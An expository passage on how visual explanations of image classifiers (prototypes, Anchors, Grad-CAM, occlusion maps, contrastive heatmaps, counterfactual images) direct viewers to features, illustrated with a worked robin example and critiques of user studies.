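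To separate the two explanations, the row would need to show a robin without leaves or leaves without a robin, along with the classifier's label for each picture. Whether the row includes such pictures depends partly on the collection they are chosen from. Bien and Tibshirani designed their method to summarise a labelled collection, and Kim and colleagues took their dog breeds from the categories in ImageNet. If the producer also starts from photographs that people have labelled "robin", a robin on snow may become a prototype even if the classifier doesn't recognise it. The viewer would then wrongly conclude that the leaves do not matter.

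It is safer to select from the images that the classifier itself labels "robin". If the classifier relies entirely on foliage, these images will not include robins on bare snow, but they may include a sparrow in a hedge. The viewer would learn more from a sparrow labelled "robin" than from another typical robin. However, MMD-critic may not select the sparrow, because the method picks images that the prototypes represent poorly and does not check which features those images would rule out.

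How the method measures similarity also matters. Two photographs can have similar pixels and still produce very different activations in the classifier. The documentation for DEEL's *MMDCritic*, a software version of the method, shows how to compare images by their activations in one of the classifier's layers. The selection then reflects how the classifier represents the images, but the viewer still sees only photographs and cannot tell why the classifier treats them as similar.

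Other cues can make up for some of this. *I-CEE* (2023) describes a framework that chooses example images to suit each user's expertise and shows each image with the model's decision and an explanation of that decision. A beginner and an ornithologist could therefore see different photographs of robins, and neither would have to rely on the photographs alone.

### How clear examples affect trust

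The choice of examples can also change how much people trust a model. Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Caution to the Exemplars*, studied this with 320 participants, using one image dataset and one tabular dataset. They showed people explanations of a model's decisions on ambiguous examples, where human raters disagreed about the correct label, or on unambiguous ones, where the raters agreed.

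Unambiguous examples increased trust when the explanation was plausible. When the explanation was highly implausible, they helped participants notice the problem, and trust fell. The effects also depended on whether the data were images or a table.

This matters for audits, which often leave time for only a few examples. If a heatmap marks the leaves beside an unmistakable robin, an auditor is likely to notice the problem. But a heatmap that marks the robin's breast will look plausible even if the classifier does not use it, and a clear photograph could increase the auditor's trust in that mistaken explanation. Leemann and colleagues measured trust, so their results do not show whether clear examples help people find the intended feature.

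### Marked images and the scope of Anchors

Heatmaps and related methods add a marker to a single photograph. They may lay colours over the image, show a separate map beside it or mask the areas that contributed little. Any of these can direct the viewer to the breast and away from the leaves, even when both appear in every available photograph. But these explanations are local, so the viewer does not learn whether the breast will matter in the next photograph.

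Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), is meant to fix this by stating when its explanation applies. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions make a particular output highly probable. Suppose a model decides on loans from a table of applicants, and the method produces this anchor: "If income is below 20,000 and there is no guarantor, the model refuses the loan in 95 per cent of cases." An applicant with an income of 15,000 and no guarantor can expect to be refused, and one with a guarantor knows that the rule does not cover her.

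The viewer also needs to know how many cases meet a rule's conditions. A rule with ten conditions might almost always be right but apply to hardly any cases. Anchors can produce several rules to cover more of the model's behaviour, but Mann notes that the viewer then has to combine them, which makes misreading more likely.

For a photograph, the conditions are "super-pixels", which are patches of the image. The anchor for a robin might be the patch that contains its breast and part of its face. The rule has the same form as the one about loans. If this patch is present, the classifier will probably answer "robin". But this rule is much harder to apply. Every row of the loan table has an entry for income, and anyone can check whether it is below 20,000. A new photograph will almost never contain exactly the same patch of pixels, and the rule does not specify how close the match must be. It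 is unclear whether a slightly yellower breast would count, or the same breast on the other side of the picture. Mann takes this point from the statistician Christoph Molnar and concludes that anchors for images are closer to samples than they first appear. An image anchor has a stated scope, but the viewer has to identify the relevant feature of the patch before she can use the anchor.

### Generated prototypes

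Producers who generate an image are not limited to combinations of features that happen to occur in photographs. Mann considers feature visualizations already close to exemplars because they leave out many incidental features, although the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues show that they can be unfaithful. A newer method, ProDG, combines generated images with selection and a marker. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, designed it for situations in which the original data are off limits, for example because they are medical records. It has three main steps:

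1. Combine a layer's existing channels into new ones, so that each new channel responds to one visual feature as far as possible. The classifier's last layer reverses this change, so its answers stay the same.
2. Adjust the input to an image generator until its pictures activate a chosen channel strongly and the others weakly. Repeat the first two steps in alternation.
3. For a given photograph, find the channels that contributed most to the classifier's answer. Generate several pictures for each one and draw a box round the area where the channel responds most.

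The method uses "purity" to measure how well a picture isolates a channel. Purity is the channel's activation at the point where it is strongest, divided by the length of the vector of all the channels' activations at that point. If the chosen channel has an activation of 3 and the only other active channel has an activation of 4, the purity is 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.6. It would be 1 if no other channel were active there.

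The result is a row of generated pictures with boxes that mark where the viewer should look for what stays the same. However, a box round a tortoise's shell still contains a shape, a colour and a pattern, and the pictures also have backgrounds because the generator produces complete scenes.

Borycki and colleagues argue that their method is faithful because the classifier's outputs stay the same with the new channels. This does not establish that a generated picture contains only what a channel responds to in real photographs, since the generator may add things that usually accompany an object. The researchers acknowledge that the method may struggle with features that are foreign to the generator.

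Participants in the user study saw a guide to what prototypes are and how to read them, then answered an online questionnaire. In one task, they chose which of two explanations better matched a photograph. ProDG had generated one starting from the names of the classes that most strongly activated its channels, and the other starting from random classes. For ImageNet photographs, participants chose the first 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did less well with photographs of bird species, which tend to look alike.

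Borycki and colleagues report 57 and 59 per cent for two earlier methods, EPIC and InfoDisent, which use crops from real photographs. The task as they describe it makes sense only for ProDG, so it is unclear whether these numbers are comparable. In a separate task, participants compared all three methods. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). The paper reports significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but "no significant connection" between ProDG and EPIC. If this means that ProDG and EPIC did not differ significantly, it is hard to reconcile with the ranks, because those two are the furthest apart. The paper also does not give the number of participants, so the ranking is weak evidence that any of these methods is better.

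This study is also limited as a test of how well the pictures point to features, because a participant can match one tortoise to another without knowing whether the channel responds to the shell's outline or its pattern. No task required people to name the feature or predict how the classifier would label an altered picture.

### Contrasts and concepts

Counterfactual methods provide the contrast that a row of typical robins lacks, because the viewer can compare the original photograph with an altered one. Real photographs can also provide contrast. Poché and colleagues define a natural counterfactual as the training image closest to the original that the classifier answers differently, and a semi-factual as the image furthest from the original that still gets the same answer. For the robin, these might be a flycatcher on a similar branch and a robin seen from behind on snow. However, a second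 real photograph usually differs from the first in many ways, unlike a careful edit.

Concept-based methods like TCAV describe a feature in words. A viewer who reads "striped" knows that the feature is a pattern and not a shape or colour, which a marker cannot show. When a concept has no label, Poché and colleagues consider examples the easiest way to communicate it. The examples are often image patches, so the viewer again has to work out what the pictures have in common.

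The table below lists the cues each method normally supplies before the producer adds any others. The last column gives the scope of each explanation, which only Anchors provides as a condition that a new case must meet. None of the methods supplies instructions. There is a guide to ProDG's prototypes, but the researchers prepared it for their study.

| Method | Selection | Marker | Contrast | Removal | Words | Instructions | Stated scope |
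|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Typical members of a class |
| Prototypes with criticisms | Yes | No | Weak | No | No | No | Typical and unusual members of a class |
| Influential training images | Yes | No | If opposing images are included | No | No | No | One answer or the whole model |
| Top-activating images | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | One unit, near its strongest response |
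| Heatmap | No | Yes | No | If it masks the rest | No | No | One image |
| Anchors | No | Yes, for images | No | If it shows only the patches | Yes, for tables | No | Any case that meets the conditions, which are hard to check for images |
| Feature visualization | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | One unit or class |
| Generated prototypes (ProDG) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | The main channels behind one answer |
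| Counterfactual image | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | One image |
| Concept-based method (TCAV) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | One class |

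## Marking the region

Explanations usually mark a region with a heatmap. A heatmap's appearance depends on both the network and how someone chose to draw it, so it helps to follow one from the calculation to the finished picture.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a method for convolutional networks. In these networks each channel has a grid of activations, one for each part of the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer that still has such a grid, because its channels respond to fairly complex patterns and their positions are still known. It has four steps:

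1. Calculate the gradient of the class output with respect to every activation in the layer. The gradient is the rate at which the output would rise if that activation rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients within each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
3. For each square of the grid, multiply each channel's activation by the channel's weight and add up the results.
4. Replace any negative total with 0.

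If *y* is the class output, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the activation of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* the number of squares in the grid, then the weight of channel *k* is

αₖ = (1 / *Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

and the heatmap is

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

Suppose the layer has only two channels, each with a 2-by-2 grid. The first responds to warm colours and the second to leaves. For the class "robin", the gradients in the first channel are 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, so its weight is 0.5. In the second channel they are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and 0, so its weight is −0.2. The table shows the rest of the calculation, with the values in the last column divided by the largest one for display.

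| Square | Warm colours | Leaves | 0.5 × warm colours − 0.2 × leaves | Heatmap | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

The top right square, which contains the robin's breast, gets the highest value. The leaves in the two left squares lowered the score for "robin", but those squares end up at 0, as they would if the classifier had ignored them. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show only evidence for the class, and they found that maps without this step were worse at locating objects. In a later version of the paper, they also reverse the sign of the gradients to map the evidence against a class. Here, the reversed map would mark the bottom left square most strongly.

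Averaging the gradients also loses information about position, because each channel gets the same weight everywhere in the image. If warm colours raised the score only near the middle of a photograph, Grad-CAM would still mark a warm patch at the edge.

The grid is also coarse. In the networks AlexNet and VGG it has 14 by 14 squares, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each square covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between squares. In the example, the centre of the picture would get a rescaled value of 0.39, the average of the four squares, although the network computed nothing for that point. The soft edges of the coloured cloud on a Grad-CAM picture come from this enlargement, not from the outline of the bird. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got steadily worse the earlier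 the layer, because units there respond to small local patterns instead of recognisable parts of objects.

### Covering parts of the image

Another way to make a heatmap is to cover different parts of the photograph in turn. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slide a patch across the image, run the classifier at each position and record how far the class output falls. If the output for "robin" is 9 with nothing covered, and it falls to 4 with the breast covered and to 8.8 with some leaves covered, the map has a value of 5 at the breast and 0.2 at the leaves.

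Occlusion takes one run of the classifier for each position of the patch, or 196 runs for a 14-by-14 map. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained very similar maps from the two methods.

Covering part of a picture measures the classifier's response to an actual change, while a gradient only describes its response to a tiny one. But the patch can leave other clues visible. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) used several methods to find the most important region of an image, then covered that region. In ImageNet photographs, this never lowered the classifier's output much, probably because the pictures contain many other features it can use. Covering regions made of superpixels, the image patches that Anchors also uses, lowered the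 output even less than covering regions chosen at random.

Kenny and colleagues suspect that this happened because superpixels follow the contours of objects, so the covered area still shows the object's shape. When they instead covered everything except the chosen region, superpixels did well. For the robin, a grey patch that fits the breast exactly removes its colour and texture but keeps its outline. If the output hardly changes, the classifier may be relying on the outline, so the result wouldn't show that the breast doesn't matter.

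### Drawing the map

Both methods produce a grid of numbers that someone has to turn into a picture, most often by laying colour over the photograph. Viewers can see at once which part of the bird the overlay covers, but it changes the colours underneath. For example, a reddish pixel on the robin's breast with red, green and blue values of 200, 80 and 40 turns mustard (228, 168 and 20) under a bright yellow overlay at half opacity. This is a problem if the feature is breast colour, because the viewer needs to see the original colour.

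Lowering the overlay's opacity preserves more of the photograph but makes moderate values harder to tell from low ones. The producer can also let the opacity rise with the value, which keeps unimportant areas clear but hides the photograph most where the classifier's evidence is strongest.

A separate map avoids this problem by leaving the photograph's colours intact. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) placed one below each photograph in a user study. With this layout, the viewer has to match positions between two pictures, which is difficult when the mark is small or the photograph is cluttered. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) alternated between the photograph and the map every half second in the same place on the screen. This makes positions easy to match and leaves the photograph uncovered half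 of the time, but it doesn't work in print.

An outline or box keeps everything inside it visible, but it replaces a gradual change in values with a sharp edge, so a viewer cannot tell whether the values just outside the line were nearly as high as those inside. It isn't clear whether outlines or overlays work better for viewers in general. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, described in "Adding a contrast", people did slightly better with an overlay than with an outline (70.6 against 67.0 per cent).

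The producer needs a threshold to draw an outline or box. Selvaraju and colleagues kept all values above 15 per cent of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. In the worked example, this threshold would keep both squares on the right, while one of 60 per cent would keep only the top one. Boxing a single area can also hide something important, because if the map marks the breast and a separate clump of leaves, only the larger gets a box.

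They tested these boxes on the ImageNet localization task, which requires the right label and a box that fits the object. With the network VGG-16, 56.5 per cent of top answers failed. The label was wrong in 30.4 per cent, so in about 26 per cent the label was right but the box did not fit. A poor fit isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation. If the classifier uses only the robin's breast, a box around the whole bird would be less faithful than one that leaves out the head and tail.

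A box's size can also have nothing to do with the image. One of the methods by Kenny and colleagues always boxes a single square of the network's grid, so the box may cut through the robin's breast or include some of the branch. Viewers who take the box's edges for the edges of the feature will be wrong.

The colour scale needs a key. In one figure in the Grad-CAM paper, red marks strong evidence in the Grad-CAM maps but blue marks it in the maps made by covering parts of the image, and only the caption explains this. *ProtoP-OD* (2024), which presents an object detector, uses bright yellow for 100 per cent and dark blue for 0. The percentage is one prototype's share of all prototype activation at that place, where a prototype is a pattern the model has learned. A bright yellow spot can therefore mean that the prototype was strongly active or that no other prototype was active there.

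Most maps also rescale the original numbers, which hides how strong the evidence was. If every activation in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the last column of the table would be the same. So if the maps of two robin photographs show the same bright yellow on the breast, a viewer can't conclude that the breast mattered equally in both. That comparison requires one scale for both maps, with the values printed beside it.

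### What a marked breast leaves open

Even a clear and faithful heatmap marks only a region of the image. If it highlights a robin's breast, it could look the same whether the classifier uses the breast's colour, texture or shape. To predict what the classifier will do with a black-and-white photograph of a robin, we need to know which of these it uses.

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this gap in their own pictures. Grad-CAM marked the cat in a photograph that the network had labelled "tiger cat", but the map didn't show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They addressed this with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the map by a much finer one from Guided Backpropagation. The result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, which are plausible features of a tiger cat. But Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomization checks by Adebayo and colleagues, so the stripes may be visible because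 they are in the photograph and not because the network used them.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give a similar example with a basketball photograph that a network labelled "volleyball". They mapped the evidence for each of the two classes, but the maps did not explain the confusion. Their system, FaCT, breaks the network's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, draws a separate map for each feature, and shows other photographs that activate it. For the basketball photograph, features for balls, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to both classes, which makes the mistake much easier to understand.

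FaCT uses a special kind of network in which the contributions of all features sum exactly to the class output, and the contributions of all pixels sum exactly to a feature's activation. In a picture of a school bus, for example, a feature for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3 per cent of the class output. This rules out one source of unfaithfulness, since nothing that affected the output is missing from the sum. However, the network recalculates the weights in these sums for every image, so they do not show what would happen if the bus were blue. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted features in order of their contribution, and the class output fell faster than when they ordered the features by other measures of importance. The method also cannot explain an arbitrary existing classifier, because it needs this kind of network with the autoencoder built in.

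With an ordinary heatmap, the viewer can still learn from how far the mark extends. The instructions for the FaCT user study illustrate this with a row of pictures that all contain black areas. The map doesn't mark the whole of each black area, so black is not the feature. Similarly, if the map marks the robin's breast but not red berries in the same photograph, colour alone can't be the feature, whereas if it marks both, colour is more likely. This only works if the map is fine enough to separate the berries from their surroundings, which a grid of 14 by 14 squares often isn't.

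Some features do not belong to any one region of the image. Suppose the classifier is more likely to answer "robin" when a photograph is bright overall, perhaps because most of its training pictures of robins were taken in snow. Every part of the image then contributes about equally, and an accurate heatmap would be almost uniform. Rescaling can then produce a misleading bright spot. If the four squares of a small map have values of 1.00, 1.02, 0.99 and 1.01, and software stretches them to run from 0 to 1, they become 0.33, 1, 0 and 0.67. The viewer sees a bright spot at the top right, where the bird happens to be, and cannot tell that the differences were tiny. The same problem arises with contrast, blur or a colour cast over the whole picture. A heatmap is the wrong cue for such features, and the producer would do better to show a second version of the photograph with, for example, the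 brightness changed.

### Learning categories from marked pictures

A marked region doesn't show which feature within it is meant, but it may still help people find that feature, especially if they see many marked pictures. Mac Aodha and colleagues tested this with people who were learning to sort images into categories. The images were photographs of five species of butterfly, scans of retinas that were healthy or had one of two conditions, and handwritten examples of three Chinese characters.

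Each combination of image set and teaching method had about 40 participants. They saw 20 pictures one at a time and guessed the category of each. Some then saw only the correct label, while others also saw a heatmap from Class Activation Mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises. Afterwards everyone sorted 20 new pictures without feedback. The fairest test of the heatmaps compares the two groups whose teaching pictures were chosen at random.

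| Pictures | Guessing | Correct with labels only | Correct with labels and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 20% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Retinal scans | 33% | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese characters | 33% | 47.1% | 58.9% |

Results were better with heatmaps in all three sets, by almost 12 percentage points each for scans and handwriting but only about 2 for butterflies. Mac Aodha and colleagues point out that the scans are well aligned and have no confusing backgrounds, which made the heatmaps precise. Another possible reason is that colour carries little or no information in scans and handwriting, so a marked region leaves fewer features to choose from than it does on a butterfly's wing. The experiment wasn't designed to test this. The paper gives no significance tests, and a gain of 2 points with groups of this size could easily be chance.

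Mac Aodha and colleagues also developed a teaching method, EXPLAIN, that chooses pictures which are typical and have clear heatmaps. As a measure of how hard a map is to read, they used its entropy,

difficulty = −(1 / *J*) Σⱼ *e*(*j*) log *e*(*j*),

where *e*(*j*) is the value of pixel *j*, between 0 and 1, and *J* is the number of pixels. A pixel with a value of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with a value of 0.5 adds 0.35. Maps with a compact, sharply bounded mark therefore count as easy. The measure takes no account of where the mark is, so a crisp patch on the wrong part of the picture would also count as easy.

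With EXPLAIN, participants got 72.4 per cent of the retinal scans right, but only 46.4 per cent of the Chinese characters, slightly less than with random pictures and no heatmaps. One of the first pictures it chose was an unusually difficult character that most learners got wrong. The researchers then inspected all 717 heatmaps for the characters and judged 589 to be good. The other 18 per cent did not clearly mark the strokes that matter. When they reran the experiment with these judgements and a measure of similarity based on how people grouped the characters, accuracy rose to 65.4 per cent. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from avoiding bad heatmaps.

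These participants were learning real categories, with heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. They did not have to work out a classifier's rule, which might rely on leaves or a watermark. They could also do well by looking in the right place and remembering what they saw there, without deciding whether it was a shape or a texture. The results therefore support marking regions as a way of directing attention, but give little evidence about whether people identify the intended feature.

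### The same photographs with and without maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues come closer to this question, because they asked people about features inside a network and varied only the marker. For each of 200 features in FaCT, they made two rows of the ten photographs that activated it most, one with a map below each photograph and one without maps. Participants rated how interpretable and consistent each feature was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant saw some rows with maps and some without, but never both rows for the same feature.

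The maps raised the ratings on average, particularly for features from early layers of the network, which gained about half a point. Two of the largest increases were for features that respond to upward curves (2.5 points) and to backgrounds (3 points), probably because a small curve is hard to pick out from ten busy photographs and few people would guess that a row of pictures is meant to show the background. Features from later layers more often correspond to whole objects, which viewers may spot without help.

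The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 38 people completed the survey, and they were divided among ten sets of questions, so about four people rated each version of a row. The paper also plots the comparison only for features that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those will have scored low by chance and would probably score higher with new raters even if the maps made no difference.

A high rating also doesn't mean the viewer found the right feature. Someone who sees ten marked robin breasts may give the row a 5 because she is sure the feature is colour, when the unit responds to feather texture. The study would have been more informative if participants had described the feature or picked out new photographs that contain it.

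### Marking the matching part of a second picture

Kenny and colleagues add a second marked picture from the classifier's training images. Their method first finds the most important square of the network's grid for the photograph being classified. It then searches the 50 most similar training images for the square whose activations are most similar to that square's. To exclude parts that didn't matter, it considers only squares whose importance is more than a fifth of the highest in the same image.

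The second box can narrow down the feature, depending on what it contains. If the method matches the robin's breast with a red brick, the viewer can rule out feathers and the shape of a bird. A match with another robin's breast is much less helpful, because the two share colour, texture and shape. It is also more likely, because the method looks for the closest match.

In a user study, 163 participants saw 24 photographs that a classifier had labelled wrongly, mixed with 8 that it had labelled correctly. Each photograph came with a similar training image. One group of participants saw boxes on half of the wrongly labelled photographs and their training images, and a second group saw boxes on the other half. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct.

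In Kenny and colleagues' main result, the boxed photographs in one half had an average rating of 1.93 and those in the other half 1.77 (*p* = 0.03). This compares different photographs, all with boxes, so it can't show the effect of the boxes. A later analysis compared four ambiguous pictures from one half with and without boxes, and participants rated them 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data and used a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.036), which counts only differences in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

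If the effect is real, the boxes made people more willing to accept a wrong label. Kenny and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the ambiguous pictures could reasonably have more than one label. In their example, the classifier gave the label "lemon" to a pot pie decorated with lemons, and the box showed that it was responding to the lemons. The viewer only had to know which object the classifier had used, and a box shows that well. It would not have helped her tell whether the classifier recognised the lemon by its colour or by the segments of its flesh.

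In *This part looks alike this*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) mark what a case and its nearest prototype have in common, but in tables instead of images. Because each column of a table holds a single feature, a mark on the "ripeness" column of a table of apples can only refer to ripeness, while a mark on a photograph of an apple might refer to its colour, gloss or outline.

Their method starts with a score for how much each feature contributed to the model's answer, calculated separately for the apple and for the prototype. It squares each score and divides it by the sum of the squares for that apple, which gives the feature's share. It then multiplies a feature's two shares and marks the feature if the product is above the average for all features. In their example, an apple has scores of 3.65 for ripeness, −1.72 for sweetness and −2.77 for size, the prototype has 3.16, −3.07 and −0.97,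 and both have four less important features. The formula gives products of 0.23 for ripeness, 0.05 for sweetness and 0.01 for size, and the average over all seven features is 0.04, so the method should mark ripeness and sweetness. The paper's table lists higher values and also marks size, which doesn't follow from the formula.

Karolczak and Stefanowski call the marked features "alike parts", but the features are alike in importance and not necessarily in value. In one of their examples, from a table of diabetes patients, the method marks age although the patient is 36 and the prototype 51. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so the method could mark a feature that counted for the answer in one case and against it in the other. A version for images would have the same weakness, and viewers would probably assume that two marked regions look alike.

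The 2025 paper claims that alike parts improve users' comprehension, but its experiments involved no users and measured how well the selected prototypes predicted the correct answers. An extended version, *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), compares the above-average rule with other rules for how many features to mark and finds that it usually marks the most. It also acknowledges that the claim about comprehension rests on indirect measures and still needs to be tested with people.

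## Adding a contrast

A marker can't show whether the classifier relied on the colour, texture or shape of the robin's breast, but a second picture can. Suppose the viewer also sees the same robin with a grey breast, and the classifier no longer labels it "robin". The two pictures have the same feathers, outline, pose and leaves, so only the colour can explain why the labels differ.

### One robin, edited twice

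The table shows invented scores for an original photograph and two edited versions.

| Picture | "Robin" | "Flycatcher" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast, green leaves (original) | 9.0 | 4.0 | Robin |
| Grey breast, green leaves | 3.5 | 5.5 | Flycatcher |
| Red breast, snow instead of leaves | 8.7 | 4.1 | Robin |

Greying the breast lowers the score for "robin" by 5.5 and changes the answer, so the colour matters. But both pictures in this pair have leaves, which might account for part of the remaining 3.5 points. The snow picture tests this, and the score falls by only 0.3. If the classifier had responded to the contrast between red and green, both edits would have lowered the score considerably.

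The classifier's answer has to appear beside each picture, preferably with the score. Without the answer, a viewer could think the grey-breasted robin shows how much a robin can vary and still get the label.

Viewers also can't tell from the pair how specific the feature is. The grey breast shows that some colours don't count, but not whether yellow would. If a robin with a yellow breast scored 8, the feature would be something like "warm colour", and if it scored 4, it would be closer to "red". The producer should choose an altered colour that distinguishes between the readings viewers are likely to confuse.

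### Photographs that barely activate the unit

When the explanation is about a unit, the easiest contrast to add is a real photograph that hardly activates the unit. The producer has already run a large collection of images through the network to find those that activate the unit most, so they can find those that activate it least without running the network again. If the top photographs show red-breasted birds among leaves and the low ones show grey-breasted birds among leaves, the viewer can rule out the leaves as the feature that activates the unit.

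The photograph with the lowest activation may not help, though. A sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on most images, so thousands of photographs can tie for lowest. If the top photographs show robins and the contrast shows a lorry, they differ in almost every respect, so the contrast rules out almost no explanations of what activates the feature. A low-activating photograph that otherwise resembles the top ones is a better choice.

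Even then, the viewer may not be sure which feature is meant. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that seems to respond to pale tail feathers. A viewer who sees only high- and low-activating photographs could also conclude that it responds to the position of the tail, to how prominent the tail is, or to birds in flight.

### Near misses from another class

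A near miss is an image that closely resembles the original but gets a different label. It clarifies a class the way the choreographer's "this, not that" clarifies a movement. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to choose near misses among bird photographs and find the parts that matter. The method selects another species that human annotations show has similar attributes, then a photograph of that species in which the bird's body parts are in similar positions.

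Their method looks for the smallest number of squares in the network's grid that it must replace with squares from the near miss to change the answer. If *f*(*I*) stands for the activations of the original image and *f*(*I*′) for those of the near miss, the activations after the replacement are

(1 − *a*) ∘ *f*(*I*) + *a* ∘ *P* *f*(*I*′).

Here *a* is 1 for each replaced square and 0 for the others, *P* determines which square of the near miss goes where, and ∘ multiplies square by square. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method tries each single replacement (49 × 49 = 2,401 for a 7 by 7 grid). It keeps the one that most increases the probability of the rival class and repeats this until the answer changes. This took 5.3 replacements on average with a similar species and 7.4 with a random one.

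The rival class largely determines which feature the contrast shows. Goyal and colleagues found that the most important square in the original stayed the same 78 per cent of the time when they changed the photograph of the rival species, but only 42 per cent of the time when they changed the species itself. A producer who wants to show a robin's breast colour therefore needs a rival whose breast is a different colour. If the rival were a red-breasted flycatcher, the contrast would leave out the red breast the two birds share and direct the viewer to the robin's red face, even if the breast contributes more to the score.

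Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their contrasts help people learn bird species. At the time, they knew of only one other study that had used visual explanations for teaching, by Mac Aodha and colleagues. Goyal's team tested 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student learned to distinguish two species from 9 training pictures, then labelled 5 new ones from memory. After a wrong answer in training, some students were told only that it was wrong, some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and some saw boxes on the decisive parts of the two birds.

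Students got 71.1 per cent of the test pictures right without explanations, 74.3 per cent with Grad-CAM and 78.8 per cent with the contrasting boxes. The boxes' advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of only 87 per cent, and their advantage over Grad-CAM reached 51 per cent. Researchers usually require 95 per cent. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7 per cent without explanations and 72.4 per cent with the boxes.

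The boxes left the rest of the bird visible, so participants could have learned from other parts of the picture. *SCOUT* (2020) describes a follow-up that lit only the contrasting regions. Participants reached 95 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when the whole image was lit and 60 per cent when the lit regions were random. The comparison with whole images is fairer, since lighting only random regions may have hidden what participants needed to see.

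### Heatmaps against a rival class

A heatmap can also include a contrast. Grad-CAM marks everything that raises the score for "robin", including regions that raise the score for similar birds just as much. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, instead calculate the map from the difference between two class outputs. Each channel's weight becomes

α = α(target) − γ α(rival),

where the two weights on the right are the ones that Grad-CAM would give the channel for each class. The number γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0 the result is an ordinary Grad-CAM map, and the default is 0.6.

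Suppose one channel responds to a red breast and another to a red face. The rival class is the red-breasted flycatcher, which has a grey face. Each region in the table activates only one channel, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Region | Activation | Weight for "robin" | Weight for "flycatcher" | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Face | 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

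The brightest spot moves from the breast to the face. Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other would give a slightly different result. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with 0, so the flycatcher's map would be 0 at the face, and the difference there would be 1.2. The subtraction would lose the evidence that a red face counts against "flycatcher". Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps produced noisier pictures.

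In one example, Grad-CAM marks the body of a blue grosbeak, and its map for the grandala, another blue bird, is nearly identical. Finer-CAM marks the wings, where the two species differ in colour. In another example, the marked region changes from the wing to the head to the back as the comparison class changes. Whoever produces such a map should therefore name the comparison class in the caption and show a picture of it, because a viewer who has never seen a grandala cannot tell what is distinctive about the grosbeak's wings.

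To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues hid the pixels that were brightest in each map, 5 per cent of the total, and subtracted the fall in the rival's probability from the fall in the target's. On a collection of 525 bird species, Grad-CAM scored 0.174 and Finer-CAM 0.192. The two methods scored almost the same on a standard measure based only on the target class. The new measure tests for what Finer-CAM is designed to do, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most similar class as the rival optimises it directly. They didn't test whether people read the maps better.

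The contrast can also hide a fault in the classifier. One of the Grad-CAM maps marks the beach behind a bird. Finer-CAM suppresses such backgrounds when the rival species tends to share them, which Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage. But if the beach raises the scores of both species, the classifier relies on it. A developer looking for faults would want to see that reliance, so she needs the ordinary map as well.

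### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image gives the producer more control than a near miss, because the second picture can keep the original's pose, lighting and background. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the usual search as an optimization problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) such that *f*(*x*′) < 0 and *x*′ ∈ *M*.

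Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered one, and *d* is the distance between them. *f* is positive while the classifier keeps its original answer. *M* is the data manifold, roughly the set of images that could pass for real ones of this kind. In the first table, *f* could be the score for "robin" minus the score for "flycatcher". Then *f* is 5 for the original, −2 with the breast greyed and 4.6 with snow, so only the grey-breasted robin is a counterfactual.

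In practice, an image generator keeps the search within *M*. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. If the search weren't limited to *M*, it could easily end in an adversarial image, with changes too slight for a viewer to notice.

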